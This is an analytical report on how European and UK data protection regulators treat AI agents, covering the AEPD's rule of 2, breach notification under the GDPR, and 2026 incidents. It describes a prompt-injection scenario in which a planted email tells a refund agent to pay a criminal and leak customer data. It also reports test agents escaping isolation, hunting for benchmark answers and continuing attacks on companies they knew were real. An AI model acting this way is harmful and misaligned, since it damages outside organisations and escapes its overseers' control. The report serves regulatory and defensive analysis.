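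| Measure | What the organisation builds | Related duty |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | A list of the data and services the agent may use for each purpose | Data minimisation (Article 5) |
| Separate memory | Separate stores for different purposes and, where needed, for each case and user | Purpose limitation (Article 5) |
| Logs | A record of the data used, the sources opened and the services called | Accountability (Article 5) |
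| Retention | Deletion deadlines for each component and type of data | Storage limitation (Article 5) |
| Human approval | A stop before sensitive or irreversible actions | Data protection by design (Article 25) |
| Rule of 2 | Limits on combining untrusted input, sensitive data and automatic action | Security (Article 32) |

The AEPD wants access limits to apply to each step of a task as well as to the whole task. When an agent answers an email, for example, the step that checks the grammar does not need the recipient's name, while the step that sends the message needs the name but does not need to analyse the text. An agent should also have only the privileges it needs, and any extra permissions should expire, so giving OpenClaw access to the whole computer goes far beyond what the AEPD wants.

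Memory is a problem that older office software rarely had. An agent may store details of one customer's complaint so that it can handle the next one better. If it keeps all its memories in a single store, another customer could use prompt injection to extract those details. The AEPD therefore recommends dividing the memory, and asks whether the agent needs to remember past customers by name. It also suggests letting users switch off long-term memory for some tasks, and points out that this is different from telling an agent to disregard something, since an address may stay in the database even if the agent says it will forget it.

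A company needs logs to meet its duty to show what its agent did, but they can become a second collection of everyone's personal data or a tool for watching employees. The problem is worst when several departments share one language model, because its log would contain all their requests. The AEPD's solution is to log only the origin and type of each request at the shared model, and have each department record the content under its own rules and deletion deadlines. This takes more work than one central log, but leaves very little for an attacker to find at the shared model.

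To investigate a mistake, the company may also have to reproduce the agent's decision. The AEPD suggests recording the inputs, the data that passed between steps and the settings that control the model's randomness. Without these records, a second run may take a different path and be no help in understanding the first.

An agent should need human approval before it permanently deletes data, sends a communication or makes a payment. The AEPD would also require approval when the agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The person who approves needs the authority to refuse, enough training to understand the decision, and enough time to examine it, which an employee who has to approve 400 actions an hour does not have.

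The AEPD does not expect every organisation to adopt every measure on its long list. It warns against piling up measures for show and asks for evidence that each one works. This is sensible, but a company therefore cannot prove compliance by ticking off the guidelines, and two competent engineers could disagree about how much separation a given agent needs.

### What the rule of 2 says

The rule of 2 is the most concrete test in the guidelines. It began in 2021 as a security rule for web browsers, and others, including Meta, have since adapted it for agents. The AEPD describes it as a simplified way to set a minimum that nobody should ever go below. The rule concerns three properties of an agent:

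1. It processes input that nobody has made safe, such as incoming email.
2. It can reach sensitive information.
3. It can act automatically.

An agent with all three "should not be allowed". The AEPD says that an organisation could, at best, manage the three combinations of two, and it attaches a condition to each. The Spanish original sets the same conditions.

| Combination | Condition |
|---|---|
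| Untrusted input and sensitive information | No automatic action without human supervision, whether its effect is inside or outside the organisation |
| Sensitive information and automatic action | Guarantees that the information, internal or external, is secure and that nobody has tampered with it |
| Untrusted input and automatic action | No access to sensitive information or personal data |

The first condition allows an agent to act as long as a person supervises it. The last is stricter than it looks, because it excludes all personal data, including data few people would call sensitive. Almost every incoming email contains a name or an address, so the condition, taken literally, rules out any agent that reads ordinary email.

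The AP's advice on OpenClaw resembles an attempt to meet the rule. OpenClaw has all three properties, because it reads untrusted material, reaches sensitive data and acts by itself. Keeping it away from passwords and staff files removes most of its access to sensitive data. The advice makes an attack much less harmful, but an agent still connected to a mailbox would not satisfy the AEPD's version of the rule.

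### An agent that pays refunds

Suppose a furniture shop has an agent that reads incoming email, looks up customer records and sends refunds. A customer writes that a table arrived broken, and the agent finds the order and returns €180. The agent has all three properties, so the AEPD's rule forbids this design even if every refund so far has been correct.

A criminal could email the shop a complaint about a chair, with hidden instructions for the agent to send €900 to a new bank account and attach the customer list to its reply. If the agent follows them, the shop loses money and its customers lose control of their data, but a data protection authority is concerned only with the data.

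The smallest change that brings the agent within the rule is to have an employee review its decisions before they take effect. The agent still reads the complaint and finds the order, but it only prepares the refund. The employee sees the amount, the order and the bank account, notices that the account is new, and rejects the refund.

Approving only the payments is not enough, because the AEPD also counts writing a reply, changing the agent's long-term memory and copying sensitive information elsewhere as actions. If the agent could still answer emails by itself, the criminal would not get the €900 but might get the customer list. The employee must therefore supervise these other actions too, or the shop must remove the agent's ability to perform them. The rule has no exception for small amounts. The AEPD separately suggests that users could set a spending limit above which they must approve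 a purchase, but an agent that automatically pays refunds under €50 still combines all three properties.

A shop with thousands of refunds a week may prefer to stop having the agent read customers' emails. Customers could instead log in, choose an order and select a reason from a menu. The agent could then use the records and pay refunds automatically, provided the shop could guarantee that nobody had tampered with the requests. Accepting emails only from known customers would be a much weaker safeguard, because a criminal may have taken over a customer's account.

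The third option, taking away the customer records, does not work here because the agent could not check the orders without them, and the emails would still contain personal data.

An agent can follow the rule and still break the GDPR. If the shop's agent opens a customer's entire purchase history to refund one table, it is probably processing more data than necessary, even if the employee checks the payment carefully. The AEPD calls the rule a starting point that focuses on cybersecurity. The rule is useful mainly because an engineer can apply it before switching the agent on, without having to predict every possible attack.

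### The British report

The ICO published its report on agents in January 2026, as part of a series on emerging technologies. The *Introduction* states that these reports are "not guidance or formal regulatory expectations", and *Next steps* describes the content as early thinking about speculative risks and opportunities. The report therefore sets no rules for companies, but the underlying UK law is still binding, and the report suggests how the ICO may interpret it.

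Besides vague purposes and unclear responsibility, the ICO is concerned that agents will increase the number of automated decisions about people and make it harder for people to find out who holds their data. It also worries that personal assistants may bring together a person's messages, calendar, accounts and passwords, so that a thief who breaks into the assistant doesn't have to attack each account separately.

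Another risk is that an agent will infer sensitive information that nobody gave it, such as an illness from a series of appointments. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO doubts whether explicit consent can justify this unless people have a genuine choice, such as the option to use the service without sensitive data. Without that choice, the organisation may have to restrict what the agent can infer. This is much harder than blocking access to a folder of appointments, since the agent may need to read each one for its task.

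To avoid vague purposes, the ICO recommends defining a purpose for each stage of the agent's work. It also suggests letting users choose which tools and databases the agent can open, and hiding personal data the agent doesn't need. The ICO gives three examples of poor design: a system with no clear purpose, one connected to databases it doesn't need, and one that nobody can monitor or stop.

### Where the three authorities agree and differ

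The three authorities agree that the main engineering problem is that agents have access to too much. They all treat prompt injection or similar attacks as a new security risk, and none accepts an agent's autonomy as an excuse for the organisation that uses it. A company that limited its agent's access, kept records and required approval for serious actions would be following the advice of all three.

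The authorities differ most over what to expect from users. The AP asked ordinary people, including parents, to protect themselves. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO thinks that relying on users to control agents will not always work, and that suppliers may have to build in strong controls beforehand. The AEPD lists shifting all responsibility to the user as a threat. The ICO's view is more realistic for commercial products, since few people can judge whether a plug-in is safe. But OpenClaw had no conventional supplier for the AP to regulate, and the AP could at least issue a public warning quickly.

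The authorities also wrote for different purposes. The AP named a product and told people where not to use it. The AEPD assumes that a company has decided to use agents, or soon will, and explains how to use them lawfully. It says that rejecting the technology irrationally is as harmful as accepting it uncritically. The ICO mostly raises questions and describes possible futures. For an engineer, the Spanish guidelines are the most useful of the three, although the AEPD does not supervise British companies.

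Common European rules would help companies that sell the same agent in several countries. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which the board adopted in July for public consultation, deal with collecting web data to train models, which is different from an agent opening a web page to answer a user's question. The guidelines might become relevant if the agent's developer kept the pages and trained a model on them.

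The ICO has moved closer to formal rules since January. On 8 October it announced that it had contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards, according to Heaton's *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (2026). Stan reported that Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

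The ICO also asked for evidence on how organisations control their agents, with a deadline of 20 November. The questions covered security, logging and who counts as the controller, and the answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). A week before the deadline, the ICO published *AdTech 3.0* (2026), which applies existing law to agents that plan and buy online advertising and again promises further guidance on AI. The code should carry more weight than the January report, and it could turn suggestions about access and logging into standards that a British company would need a good reason to ignore.

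## Spain's first breach report involving an AI agent, and the duty to notify

The guidance from early 2026 mostly concerns agents that an organisation runs itself. In the first breach report involving an agent that Spain's AEPD received, an attacker had used the agent to break into an organisation's systems, and the organisation reported what had happened to the personal data it held. Companies must also report many breaches caused by their own agents, which a regulator might otherwise never hear about.

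### An attack that used an agent

Francisco Pérez Bes, the AEPD's deputy director, described the case in an AEPD blog post, *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, on 14 September 2026. The agent used a well-known language model. It first looked for weaknesses in generic files, then logged in. Once inside, it searched the application for flaws on its own and found some that let it modify personal data and open invoices.

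Constantin (2026), in *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent*, notes that the AEPD named neither the organisation nor the model. The details come from the organisation's own notice, which the AEPD still had to analyse. They may change, because an organisation that has just been attacked can misread its logs and has some interest in presenting the attacker as unusually capable.

News coverage made the agent sound more independent than the AEPD had. Markovic (2026), in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, describes it as "acting on its own". That description fits the search for flaws, but Pérez Bes wrote that a third party had apparently used the agent as an instrument to link the stages of the attack. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, likewise infers that an attacker was using the agent deliberately, unlike in recent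 incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. The breach was not caused by a malfunction in an agent belonging to the organisation, and nothing in the AEPD's account suggests that it had one.

Pérez Bes also cautioned that the attacker's use of a model does not mean that anyone compromised the model or its provider's systems, or that the provider designed it for malicious use. Simon Phillips of the security company CybaVerse told Muncaster that the attacker had presumably bypassed an advanced model's safeguards. That is possible, but the attacker could also have used a model with few safeguards, or given the model instructions that looked harmless.

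The attacker is a matter for the police, and the AEPD has given no sign of investigating the model's provider. The organisation that reported the attack is therefore the easiest party for the AEPD to investigate.

The AEPD asked other organisations to explicitly cover attacks that use AI in their risk analyses, because a general reference to malware or phishing is not enough. It also asked them to review their response times, since procedures designed for human attackers may be too slow for an agent that tests several systems at once. Pérez Bes also put more weight on protecting digital identities and credentials, and Muncaster reports that he wants organisations to respond to incidents at machine speed.

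Pérez Bes acknowledged that one notice does not establish a trend, but called for an immediate review of security. That is reasonable, because most of what he recommends would also help against a human attacker. He said that basics such as keeping less data, limiting access, fixing vulnerabilities and controlling suppliers still apply.

The following month the AEPD advised individuals who use agents to set clear limits, avoid giving an agent permanent authorisations, and review its memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). The AEPD had given organisations much of the same advice in its February guidelines.

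### When an agent's mistake is a breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of, or access to, personal data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) divide breaches into three types, which can overlap. A confidentiality breach exposes data to someone with no right to see it, an integrity breach alters it, and an availability breach destroys it or cuts off access to it. The Spanish attack both exposed and altered data.

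An organisation's own agent can cause any of these. A support agent might read out another customer's address. A clinic's agent might copy one patient's allergies into another patient's file, which could be more dangerous than leaking them. An agent told to tidy a mailbox might delete the only copy of a job applicant's documents.

Even a temporary loss of access can be a breach, although the organisation may not have to report it. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that cannot open critical patient records and may have to cancel operations, which puts people at risk. Its other example is a media company that cannot send its newsletter for several hours because of a power cut, which probably doesn't put anyone at risk.

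The EDPB's definition of a breach includes incidents in an organisation's internal processing that breach security principles. A company would therefore find it hard to argue that its agent's mistake was not a breach of security just because nobody broke in. Similarly, the Garante treated the 2023 ChatGPT leak as a notifiable breach, although the cause was faulty code.

Some agent failures are not personal data breaches. If an agent deletes files that contain no personal data, the company has a security incident but nothing to report under the GDPR. An agent that downloads a whole guest list to check one name has not caused a breach either, as long as nobody without authority sees the list and the data stay intact. A false statement about someone in an agent's answer may infringe the accuracy principle without altering any stored record. Regulators will usually hear about these failures through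 complaints, audits or the press.

### Notifying the regulator

Article 33 of the GDPR requires the controller to notify the data protection authority of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The company that uses an agent is normally the controller. If a developer and a customer are joint controllers, the EDPB recommends that their contract say which of them will notify the authority.

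The controller must notify without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. A controller that takes longer must give reasons. The EDPB considers a controller aware when it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data.

After an alert, the controller may carry out a short investigation to establish whether a breach has occurred. It must start as soon as possible, and the 72 hours do not run while it investigates. If a customer sends a company clear evidence that its agent has shown them someone else's records, the company is aware of the breach at once. If the customer says only that the agent is behaving strangely, the company has time to check the logs. A company that ignores the message for two weeks may be at fault for failing to notify, even if it never became certain that a breach had occurred.

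The 72 hours start when the controller learns of the breach, whether it finds out itself or somebody tells it, even if someone else knew earlier. For example, a developer whose agent enters another organisation's systems during a test may discover the intrusion long before the victim does.

The notice must describe what happened and, where possible, the kinds of people and records affected and their approximate numbers. It must also name a contact for further questions and describe the likely consequences and what the controller has done or plans to do about them. A company that does not yet know all this can send an initial notice and add the rest in stages. This helps when an agent is involved, because reconstructing thousands of conversations may take longer than three days.

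The controller must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it does not have to report, and the authority can ask to see it. A company that decided not to report an agent's mistake should therefore be able to show why it considered the risk unlikely.

A company with its main establishment in the EU reports a cross-border breach to its lead authority. A company with no EU establishment must notify the authority in every affected country, which OpenAI failed to do in 2023. The EDPB adopted its final wording on this point on 28 March that year, five days after OpenAI's report to Ireland.

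### Telling the people affected

Article 34 sets a higher threshold for telling the people whose data the breach affected. The controller must tell them without undue delay if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. There is no 72-hour limit, but even 72 hours may be too long to wait if an agent has disclosed someone's bank details or home address. The message must explain in plain language what happened, what the consequences may be, what the controller is doing about it and whom to contact.

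The company does not have to tell people individually if it had made the data unreadable to outsiders, for example by encrypting it, or has since made the high risk unlikely to materialise. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can instead make a public announcement that informs people equally well. If the company decides not to tell people, the authority can overrule it.

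Encryption rarely helps when an agent discloses data by mistake. It protects data on a stolen laptop, but an agent has to read the data to do its job and may then disclose it in readable text. Switching the agent off prevents further disclosures but does not undo earlier ones.

### What the supplier must do

A software firm that hosts an agent for other companies is usually their processor. It must tell them about a breach without undue delay after becoming aware of it. The EDPB says the processor should not wait to assess the risk, because that is the controller's job. The controller counts as aware once the processor has told it. The processor's delay therefore does not shorten the controller's 72-hour deadline, but the processor may have infringed the GDPR.

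One mistake by a supplier can oblige many companies to report a breach. The AEPD's *Marzo 2026 Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026) highlights a month when this happened on a large scale. When a supplier's breach affects the customers of all its clients in the same way, the AEPD generally recommends that the supplier send one notice on the clients' behalf. The clients remain responsible and should agree on this arrangement in the contract in advance.

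Companies that rent the same support agent from one supplier would be wise to do this. The supplier holds the logs and can see the whole fault, while each company may know only about the complaints it receives.

### A support agent that shows the wrong records

Suppose an online pharmacy uses a support agent that a software firm hosts. An update on a Friday morning makes the agent mix up accounts, so some customers who ask about a delivery receive another customer's name, address and list of medicines. Nobody at the pharmacy notices for three days.

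| Date and time | What happens | Position under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 13 November 2026, 10:00 | The agent starts showing customers other people's orders | The breach has begun, but the pharmacy is not aware of it |
| Monday 16 November, 10:00 | A customer sends the pharmacy a screenshot of a stranger's order | The pharmacy is aware, and the 72 hours start |
| Monday 16 November, 11:00 | The pharmacy switches the agent off and asks the software firm for its logs | The pharmacy must contain the breach and assess the risk |
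| Tuesday 17 November, 15:00 | The logs show that the agent disclosed the orders of about 200 customers | The pharmacy concludes that the risk to them is high |
| Tuesday 17 November, 18:00 | The pharmacy sends an initial notice to the authority and emails the 200 customers | It has met the deadline and told people promptly |
| Thursday 19 November, 10:00 | The 72 hours end | A first notice after this point would need reasons for the delay |
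| Friday 27 November | The pharmacy sends the authority the cause of the fault and the final numbers | It completes the notice in stages |

The risk is high mainly because a list of medicines can reveal an illness, and the agent showed strangers the list together with a name and address. If the agent had shown only that an unnamed customer's parcel was late, the pharmacy might not have had to tell anyone outside the company, though it would still have had to record the incident.

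The three days before the screenshot do not make the notice late, but they could still count against the pharmacy, because under the GDPR a controller should have measures that detect a breach promptly. An authority can find security inadequate even when the notice is on time. It would ask whether anyone had tested the update, whether the system checked that each order belonged to the customer asking about it, and why no alarm went off over the weekend.

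If the software firm had spotted the fault on Saturday and decided to repair it quietly on Monday, the pharmacy's 72 hours would still have started with the screenshot. But the firm would have left its client uninformed for two days while the agent disclosed more orders, and it would find it hard to argue that this was not undue delay.

A pharmacy whose agent disclosed medical information for three days could expect less leniency than the Garante showed OpenAI over the ChatGPT leak, because that leak was shorter and exposed less sensitive data.

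### What follows a notice

Many breach notifications lead to no penalty. The AEPD's *Boletín Informativo Nº42* (2026) describes notification as part of a controller's responsibility and says it does not necessarily lead to a formal proceeding. The authority may ask for more information, order the controller to tell the people affected, or do nothing further.

The AEPD received 2,765 breach notices in 2025. According to *Cyber monday flash*, a bulletin from the law firm ECIJA, the agency had 77 breach proceedings that year, 157% more than the year before. They accounted for nearly 40% of the value of its fines, which exceeded €48 million in total. Only a small proportion of notices appear to end in a proceeding, but those that do can be expensive. The figures do not give an exact rate because the proceedings may concern breaches from earlier years.

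In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (Case C-340/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU considered whether a breach proves that security was inadequate. Hackers had taken data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency and put it online. One of those people sued the agency for compensation, saying she feared that someone would misuse her data.

The court held that a successful attack does not in itself prove the agency's security was inadequate. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, and no system can keep out every attacker, so judges must examine the actual measures. But the controller must prove that those measures were appropriate, and in a claim for compensation it cannot escape liability merely because a third party committed the attack. The court also held that fear of misuse of personal data can count as damage for which a person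 may claim compensation.

The AEPD cannot infer an infringement by the organisation in the Spanish case simply because an agent got in. The organisation will need evidence of how it protected its accounts, repaired flaws and monitored for unusual activity. It could argue that an AI-driven attack was too new to anticipate, but that argument will be weaker for later victims because the AEPD has now told organisations to include such attacks in their risk analyses.

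A company has a harder time defending itself when its own agent causes the breach, because it chose the agent, decided what the agent could access, could have tested it, and has no outside attacker to blame. The ruling would still help the company if the failure occurred despite sensible limits and careful testing.

In October 2024 an attacker entered the systems of the French telecoms companies Free and Free Mobile and reached data from about 24 million subscriber contracts, including some bank account numbers. In January 2026 the CNIL fined Free Mobile €27 million and Free €15 million. It penalised the companies for their own failings, not simply for having been attacked. It found that the login procedure for the network that staff used to work remotely was too weak, and that the companies' measures for detecting abnormal behaviour were ineffective.

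The CNIL also objected to the companies' email to subscribers because it left out information people needed to understand the consequences and protect themselves. Free Mobile had also kept data about former subscribers for too long, which gave the attacker more to take. AI was not central to the case, but an attacker's agent would look for the same kind of weak login, and a company's own agent could disclose old records that the company should have deleted.

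A company that hid a breach to avoid fines of this size, €42 million in total, would be taking a considerable risk. Failing to notify and having poor security are separate infringements, so an authority that finds out later can punish both.

### What the Spanish figures can show about AI

The AEPD publishes the number of breach notices it receives each month. The 2025 figures below come from its *Diciembre 2025 Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026), and the 2026 figures, which run to July, come from its *Julio 2026 Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026). The AEPD slightly revises the figures for some months in later reports.

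| Month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 165 | 216 |
| February | 193 | 287 |
| March | 261 | 786 |
| April | 217 | 527 |
| May | 233 | 696 |
| June | 227 | 518 |
| July | 283 | 919 |
| August | 176 | – |
| September | 233 | – |
| October | 289 | – |
| November | 216 | – |
| December | 272 | – |

The AEPD received 3,949 notices in the first seven months of 2026, two and a half times as many as in the same months of 2025. It attributes the largest increases to causes other than AI. In March, an incident at a single processor caused breaches at many controllers. In July, hotels and their booking software were a major cause. Criminals obtained guests' reservations and then contacted the guests, claiming a problem with their payment.

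Some of those criminals may have used AI to write their messages or find weak accounts. The figures do not show whether they did, because the AEPD's published categories describe how a breach happened, such as phishing or a lost device, not whether AI was involved. Victims often cannot tell either. The September case was the first in which an organisation told the AEPD that an agent had carried out the attack, but it may not have been the first such attack.

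The categories are a little more informative about mistakes by companies' own agents. The pharmacy's breach would probably come under personal data shown to the wrong person. Organisations reported 22 such cases on the AEPD's online form in December 2025 and 35 in July 2026, while the total number of forms rose from 252 to 888. The AEPD's *Junio 2026 Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026) recorded 30 for June. Unauthorised modification stayed at seven or eight in all three months. So far, the figures show no surge in agents disclosing records to the wrong people or altering them. A few such cases could still be hidden among ordinary mistakes, and companies may not notice others.

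The totals also include follow-up notices about breaches that organisations had already reported. There were 158 such notices in July. The totals are a poor measure of how many people were affected. In November 2025 the AEPD received only 216 notices, but organisations reported that they had informed or would inform about 60 million people. In July 2026 it received more than four times as many notices, but the number of people informed or to be informed was only about 1.4 million.

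A faulty agent could distort the figures as the March incident did. If a supplier hosts an agent for 300 shops and an update makes it leak data, the AEPD might receive 300 notices about one fault, or one notice if the supplier reports on behalf of all the shops. Adding a question about AI to the notification form would make the statistics more useful, especially if it distinguished an attacker's agent from the organisation's own.

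### The plan to relax the rules

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing these rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Controllers would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to result in a high risk, which is already the threshold for telling the people affected. They would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72, and would use a single EU entry point that also takes reports required by other laws, such as those on cybersecurity.

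In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion on the package. They strongly opposed the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. They supported the higher threshold for notification and the longer deadline, which they thought would reduce the burden on organisations without significantly weakening people's protection.

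The higher threshold would probably remove most of the notices the AEPD receives. In July 2026, organisations rated the consequences for the people affected as high or very high in only 58 of the 888 notices on the AEPD's form. They rated the consequences as low in 485 and medium in 194, and did not know in the other 151. These ratings do not show exactly how many notices would disappear, because risk depends on how likely the harm is as well as how severe.

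Regulators could then spend more time on serious cases, which would help an authority that received an average of about 564 notices a month between January and July 2026. But minor breaches involving agents may be valuable warnings. An agent that shows one customer's address to another has done limited harm, but the same fault could affect every company that uses the agent. Under the proposal, each company might reasonably decide that its own case did not pose a high risk, and no authority would see the pattern. Even the organisation in the September case might not have had to report the attack, depending on what the agent altered and what the invoices contained.

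Organisations would still have to record every breach internally, so an authority could discover small incidents by asking for the records. But it would need a reason to ask, and that reason is often a breach notice. A better compromise might be to relax the notification threshold for routine mistakes, such as a misaddressed letter, but keep the current one for faults in software that many organisations share.

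The 96-hour deadline is less of a concern. An extra day would help a company reconstruct what its agent had done, and the company could still send an incomplete notice before it finished. It would still have to tell people at high risk without undue delay.

None of this is law yet, because the member states still have to reach a deal with the European Parliament. Until a new law takes effect, the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold continue to apply.

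## When OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents entered other organisations' systems

In the Spanish case, an unknown attacker used an agent against an organisation. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their own agents had entered outside organisations' systems without permission. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports a similar incident at Meta. The companies had been testing how well their models could hack, and nobody intended the agents to reach real organisations. Data protection law is harder to apply to these incidents than to a support agent that leaks data, because the developer had no dealings with most of the victims and no obvious interest in their data.

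Developers test a model's hacking ability to learn which safeguards it needs. They turn off some of the usual safeguards during these tests to measure its full ability. They rely on an isolated test environment to keep the model away from the outside world, but in each incident the isolation failed.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous agent had broken into part of the systems that run its live service. The company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely with the help of AI, and had reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose agent was responsible.

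On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face while looking for the solutions to a hacking test they were taking. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The internal model carried out most of the attack. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents compromised the platform between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

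The known effect on personal data is small. In a later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face said the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. The only customer records they read were "operational metadata tied to search queries". Such a record is personal data if it includes an account name, for example, but Hugging Face did not say whether these records identified anyone.

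The agents probably processed some personal data. They had 14 login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and a credential for a named person's account relates to that person. Code repositories also normally record the name and email address of whoever made each change.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July OpenAI connected that activity with the attack and told Hugging Face, which had already stopped the intrusion.

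OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says one of its teams saw agents gain forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several such signs. In a negligence case, an authority would start with these signs.

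The incident also involved four services besides Hugging Face. The agents used one account on each, and they used a few more accounts in other tests. OpenAI said that it was notifying the services' owners, that it had found no wider damage to the services, and that the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

A later disclosure did concern OpenAI's customers. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI : des images privées d’utilisateurs envoyées par erreur*, reported on 26 September that the company's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside image-hosting sites. OpenAI acknowledged the mistake and got most of the images taken down. The incident was far smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, but it gives a privacy regulator a much simpler case.

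### Anthropic's three organisations and Google's three companies

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, versions of the company's model Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations. All six involved a test environment from Irregular, an outside firm that runs such tests for several developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup.

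The models had to break into an invented company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. In the most serious incident, the invented company shared its name with a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live business data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually identified the company as real in every run, but it did not stop.

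In another incident, code from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company that the model had not targeted, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining incident, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic named none of the organisations and did not say whether the database rows were about people, and the whole privacy case depends on whether they were. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them on 27 July. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account three days later. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular was still conducting its own investigation at that point.

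In May, Google's Gemini model got into protected systems at three companies, also during an exercise that Irregular ran. Again, an invented company had a real company's name. Google says the model stopped each time it found that the company was real. Sabin reports that Google contacted the organisations affected, but does not say when, or what data the model saw.

Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, only after *The Wall Street Journal* approached it. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), which summarises coverage by The Verge, says that Google had not disclosed them earlier because it considered them a case of "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. That distinction matters to AI researchers but is irrelevant under the GDPR, since a customer whose address an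 agent has read is no better off if the agent
 accessed the wrong company's system by mistake.

### How long the disclosures took

Anthropic and Google gave only the month of their incidents, so the table shows the shortest and longest possible delays. Google's first figure is based on the assumption that the company learned of the problem from Irregular, which says it notified the developers in late July.

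| | OpenAI at Hugging Face | Anthropic's earliest incident | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the incident (2026) | 11 July | April | May |
| Days until the developer noticed | 8 | 84–113 | About 50–90 |
| Days until it told the victim | 9 | 88–117 | Not disclosed |
| Days until it told the public | 10 | 91–120 | 110–140 |
| Days from noticing to telling the victim | 1 | 4 | Not disclosed |

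The OpenAI column starts with the first confirmed compromise of the live service. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins on 9 July, and using that date would add two days to each of the first three delays. The Anthropic column is based on the assumption that the earliest victim was one of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach.

The GDPR's 72 hours run from the moment a controller becomes aware of a breach, so the last row is a closer comparison than the delays since the start of the incidents, which are all longer than 72 hours. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day. Anthropic took four days from the first suspicious transcripts, or three from the day it had identified all the incidents, and a weekend fell in between.

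Those figures are only a rough guide, because Article 33 requires a notice to the regulator, and calling the victim does not meet that requirement. Its deadline binds a developer only if the GDPR applies to the test, the data were personal and the developer was the controller. If any of these conditions is not met, Google could wait until September, or say nothing, without breaking this rule.

The months before anyone noticed are a bigger problem than the days afterwards. No deadline directly covers that period, but an authority can treat slow detection as poor security. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped it find the fault sooner.

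### Is the developer a controller of what its agent took?

A developer can argue that it is not a controller because it never decided to process the data. Nobody at OpenAI chose to read Hugging Face's search records. Anthropic believed, and told its models, that the companies they were attacking were imaginary. In the Lithuanian app case, the health centre could be a controller because it wanted the app and helped to shape it, whereas Anthropic wanted no contact with real organisations. The security company in Anthropic's second incident best supports the developer's argument, since neither Anthropic nor the model had selected it.

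An authority would answer that the developers decided enough to be held responsible. They set the goal, supplied the tools, turned off safeguards and left the agents to work out the method. In its exercise, Anthropic told the models to break into a system and retrieve information, and by its own account put no limits on where they could look. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing such an agent is itself a decision about the processing, which fits these facts well.

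*Google Spain* also helps the authority. Google argued that its search engine collected whatever was on the web, without distinguishing personal data from anything else. The Court of Justice of the EU still held that Google was a controller, partly because a narrow reading of "controller" would have left people without effective protection. Agents raise much the same concern. An agent cannot be a controller, so if its developer isn't one either, nobody answers under the GDPR for taking the data.

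The authority's argument is stronger against Anthropic than against OpenAI, although OpenAI's incident was worse. Anthropic's models carried out the kind of attack their task called for, but against the wrong target. OpenAI's agents abandoned the method they were supposed to use and went after the answers, which is further from anything OpenAI had decided. But OpenAI had evidence from late May that its agents were getting onto the internet, and a company that continues such tests after that has a weaker claim that the consequences were not its doing. No court has decided the point for an agent, and a judge could reasonably decide either way on the break-in itself.

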